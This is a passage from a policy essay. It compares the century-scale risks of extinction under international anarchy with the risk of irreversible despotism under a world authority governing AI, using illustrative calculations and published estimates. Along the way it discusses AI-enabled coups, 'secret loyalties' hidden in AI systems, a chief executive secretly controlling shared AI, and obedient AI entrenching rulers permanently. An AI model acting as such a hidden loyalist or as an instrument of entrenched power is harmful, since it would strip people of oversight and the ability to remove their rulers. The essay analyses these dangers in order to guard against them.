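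The remedies can also shift power from one group to another instead of limiting it. Hadshar told Qureshi that audits for secret loyalties would make it harder for a company to stage a coup, but might also stop a well-meaning company from disabling a system that a government was abusing. Closer government oversight similarly helps restrain companies but makes abuse by officials easier. Hadshar is sceptical of putting all AI development into one international institution and prefers a body modelled on Intelsat that hires several competing developers.

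### Comparing the two dangers

A simple calculation shows what has to be true for a world authority to be worth its risks. The figures are illustrative. Suppose that the yearly risk of extinction under anarchy is 0.5 per cent. An authority would cut this to 0.1 per cent but add a yearly risk of irreversible despotism. If *e* is the yearly risk of extinction and *d* the yearly risk of despotism, the chance that one or the other happens within a century is

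1 − (1 − *e* − *d*)^100.

| Arrangement | Yearly risk of extinction | Yearly risk of irreversible despotism | Chance of either in a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anarchy | 0.5% | 0% | 39% |
| Safer authority | 0.1% | 0.3% | 33% |
| More dangerous authority | 0.1% | 0.5% | 45% |

The authority removes 0.4 percentage points of extinction risk a year, so it is worth having if it adds less than that in despotism risk. This assumes that the yearly risks never change, that anarchy carries no risk of despotism, and that states can found the authority without a war.

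Most importantly, the sum treats extinction and despotism as equally bad. The 45 per cent for the more dangerous authority consists of about 7.5 per cent extinction and 38 per cent despotism. Anyone who thinks despotism is less than about 85 per cent as bad as extinction should still prefer that authority to anarchy. About three-quarters of the safer authority's 33 per cent is despotism. Someone who thinks permanent despotism would be more than about 1.26 times as bad as extinction, perhaps because it would involve endless suffering, should prefer anarchy even to the safer authority.

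Published estimates provide a rough check on these figures. Michael Aird's database of estimates up to May 2020 converts several of them to yearly rates. The average for total risk is 0.22 per cent, less than half the figure assumed here for anarchy. At 0.2 per cent, anarchy would carry only an 18 per cent risk over the century, and neither authority would seem worth its risks. But the estimates measure slightly different things, and Aird warns that many of the people who made them had probably seen one another's. Those for AI alone range from James Fodor's 0.05 per cent over a century to Buck Shlegeris's 50 per cent overall. All the estimates predate today's AI systems.

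The figures for despotism look high too. Caplan's 25 per cent over a thousand years equals a constant yearly risk of about 0.03 per cent. At that rate, the authority's total risk over a century would be about 12 per cent, lower than anarchy's even if extinction risk under anarchy is 0.2 per cent a year. So Caplan's estimate, on its face, supports an authority that could reduce extinction risk this much. He could object that the yearly risk would be higher once the world had united, since his thousand years include the time before that. He also made his estimate before anyone could see how quickly AI would advance.

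80,000 Hours multiplies three guesses to estimate the chance of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century. It gives a 25 per cent chance that technology makes it possible to entrench a regime, a 25 per cent chance that somebody tries, and a 5 per cent chance that the attempt succeeds. The result is about 0.3 per cent for the century, whereas the safer authority in the table carries that much risk every year. A world authority might make success much more likely by removing the rivals who would resist. Even if success were certain, the other two guesses would put the risk at about 6 per cent for the century.

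*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* concludes that empowering a global government would probably increase existential risk overall. This could be true, but only if the risk of despotism is much higher than Caplan or 80,000 Hours suggests, or if the authority does little to prevent extinction. The second possibility deserves more attention. If the authority reduced extinction risk only from 0.5 to 0.4 per cent, an added despotism risk of just 0.1 percentage points would cancel the benefit.

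### Whether people could recover

Supporters of a world authority can reply that people may survive a despotism and later overthrow it, but they cannot recover from extinction. In a passage quoted in the older 80,000 Hours article, Ord calls a bad regime a dark age if it ends with humanity's prospects intact, and an existential catastrophe if it permanently destroys most of those prospects, even if the regime itself does not last forever. A regime that fell after a thousand years but left people too weak to avoid extinction would count as an existential catastrophe.

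This reply would have been strong in Kant's time, when he could expect a universal monarchy to break up. It still reduces the danger if some world despotisms would be temporary. If half of the despotisms that the more dangerous authority might produce eventually ended, its risk of permanent disaster would fall from 45 per cent to about 30 per cent. But even a temporary despotism can be terrible. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's people in four years, and it took a foreign army to remove them.

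The reply is much weaker against a regime with obedient AI and no foreign enemies, because such a regime might be immune to everything that ended earlier tyrannies. It also fails to defend an authority whose despotism is assumed to be irreversible. It is mainly useful as a standard for designing an authority. People should be most reluctant to grant powers that would stop them from ever removing the authority, such as an army that needs no soldiers.

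### Narrow, divided or temporary authority

A world authority need not have all the powers of a state. 80,000 Hours recommends finding out which dangers need global action, and designing institutions that intrude as little as possible and protect people's rights. An agency that counted chips and inspected data centres would have no army or police force. Its officials might take bribes or favour their own countries, but they could hardly impose a despotism.

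Limiting the authority's legal powers answers this objection well if the authority enforces a halt, but poorly if it runs the world's only advanced AI laboratory, because the laboratory might produce the means to ignore the law. The danger therefore depends less on the treaty's scope than on whether the authority, or anyone working for it, would possess AI that could overpower everyone else.

Dividing power, as Deudney proposes for nuclear weapons, makes it harder for one person to take over, but only if those who share the power are independent of one another. Five governments that must all approve a decision offer little protection if they all rely on AI from the same company and its chief executive secretly controls that AI. Buying from independent suppliers would reduce this risk, but more companies would then have systems worth stealing.

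A time limit could help more than either of these if the danger from AI is concentrated in a few decades. Suppose that extinction risk under anarchy is 0.5 per cent a year for twenty years, then falls to 0.1 per cent because people have learned to build AI safely. Without an authority, the risk over the century is about 16.5 per cent. The safer authority from the table would reduce the total to 14.8 per cent if it were dissolved after twenty years. If it lasted the whole century, the total would be 33 per cent, about twice the risk without an authority.

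The difficulty is getting a world authority's leaders to give up power. If they controlled a superintelligence, they could refuse, and the interim arrangements that MacAskill proposes for an AGI project have the same problem. Leaders of an agency that only monitored chips would find it harder to refuse, especially if the agency's powers lapsed unless governments renewed them. But governments might keep renewing them out of habit or fear, and Caplan would expect someone to keep telling them that the danger had not passed.

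### Concentration without a world authority

The comparison also assumes that no permanent despotism could arise without a world authority, which may make anarchy look safer than it is. Davidson told Gultasli that the United States might end up controlling nearly all of the most powerful AI, and MacAskill and Hadshar describe a scenario with a dominant AGI project. Neither scenario requires a treaty or an international body.

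Hadshar thinks extreme concentration of power would not require a coup. People now have some influence because companies need workers and governments need taxpayers. If AI did all the work, rulers could live on AI revenue, much as some autocracies live on oil. Elections might continue while a few people who controlled the AI systems chose the candidates, shaped the news and decided foreign policy. She also suggests that several powers might divide the world between them and have AI enforce the deal forever, though she does not claim this will be technically possible. Such a deal would create permanent despotisms without a world state.

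If anarchy carried a 0.2 per cent yearly risk of irreversible despotism on top of its 0.5 per cent risk of extinction, the chance of one or the other within a century would be about 50 per cent. Even the more dangerous authority, at 45 per cent, would then be slightly safer. The risk of despotism under anarchy seems unlikely to be zero, because the means of AI-enabled rule would be spreading among competing governments and companies.

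But the reply is a better argument for an agency that stops everyone, including itself, from building superintelligence than for an international laboratory, which would keep the means of domination for itself.

Davidson, who has studied AI-enabled coups, still wants governments to prepare an international agreement now to pause AI development together if necessary. He told Gultasli that AI could make political crises unfold about ten times faster than today, which would tempt democracies to give a trusted leader the power to act quickly. He considers that extremely dangerous. Governments that waited for such a crisis before designing an authority would have less time to limit its powers.
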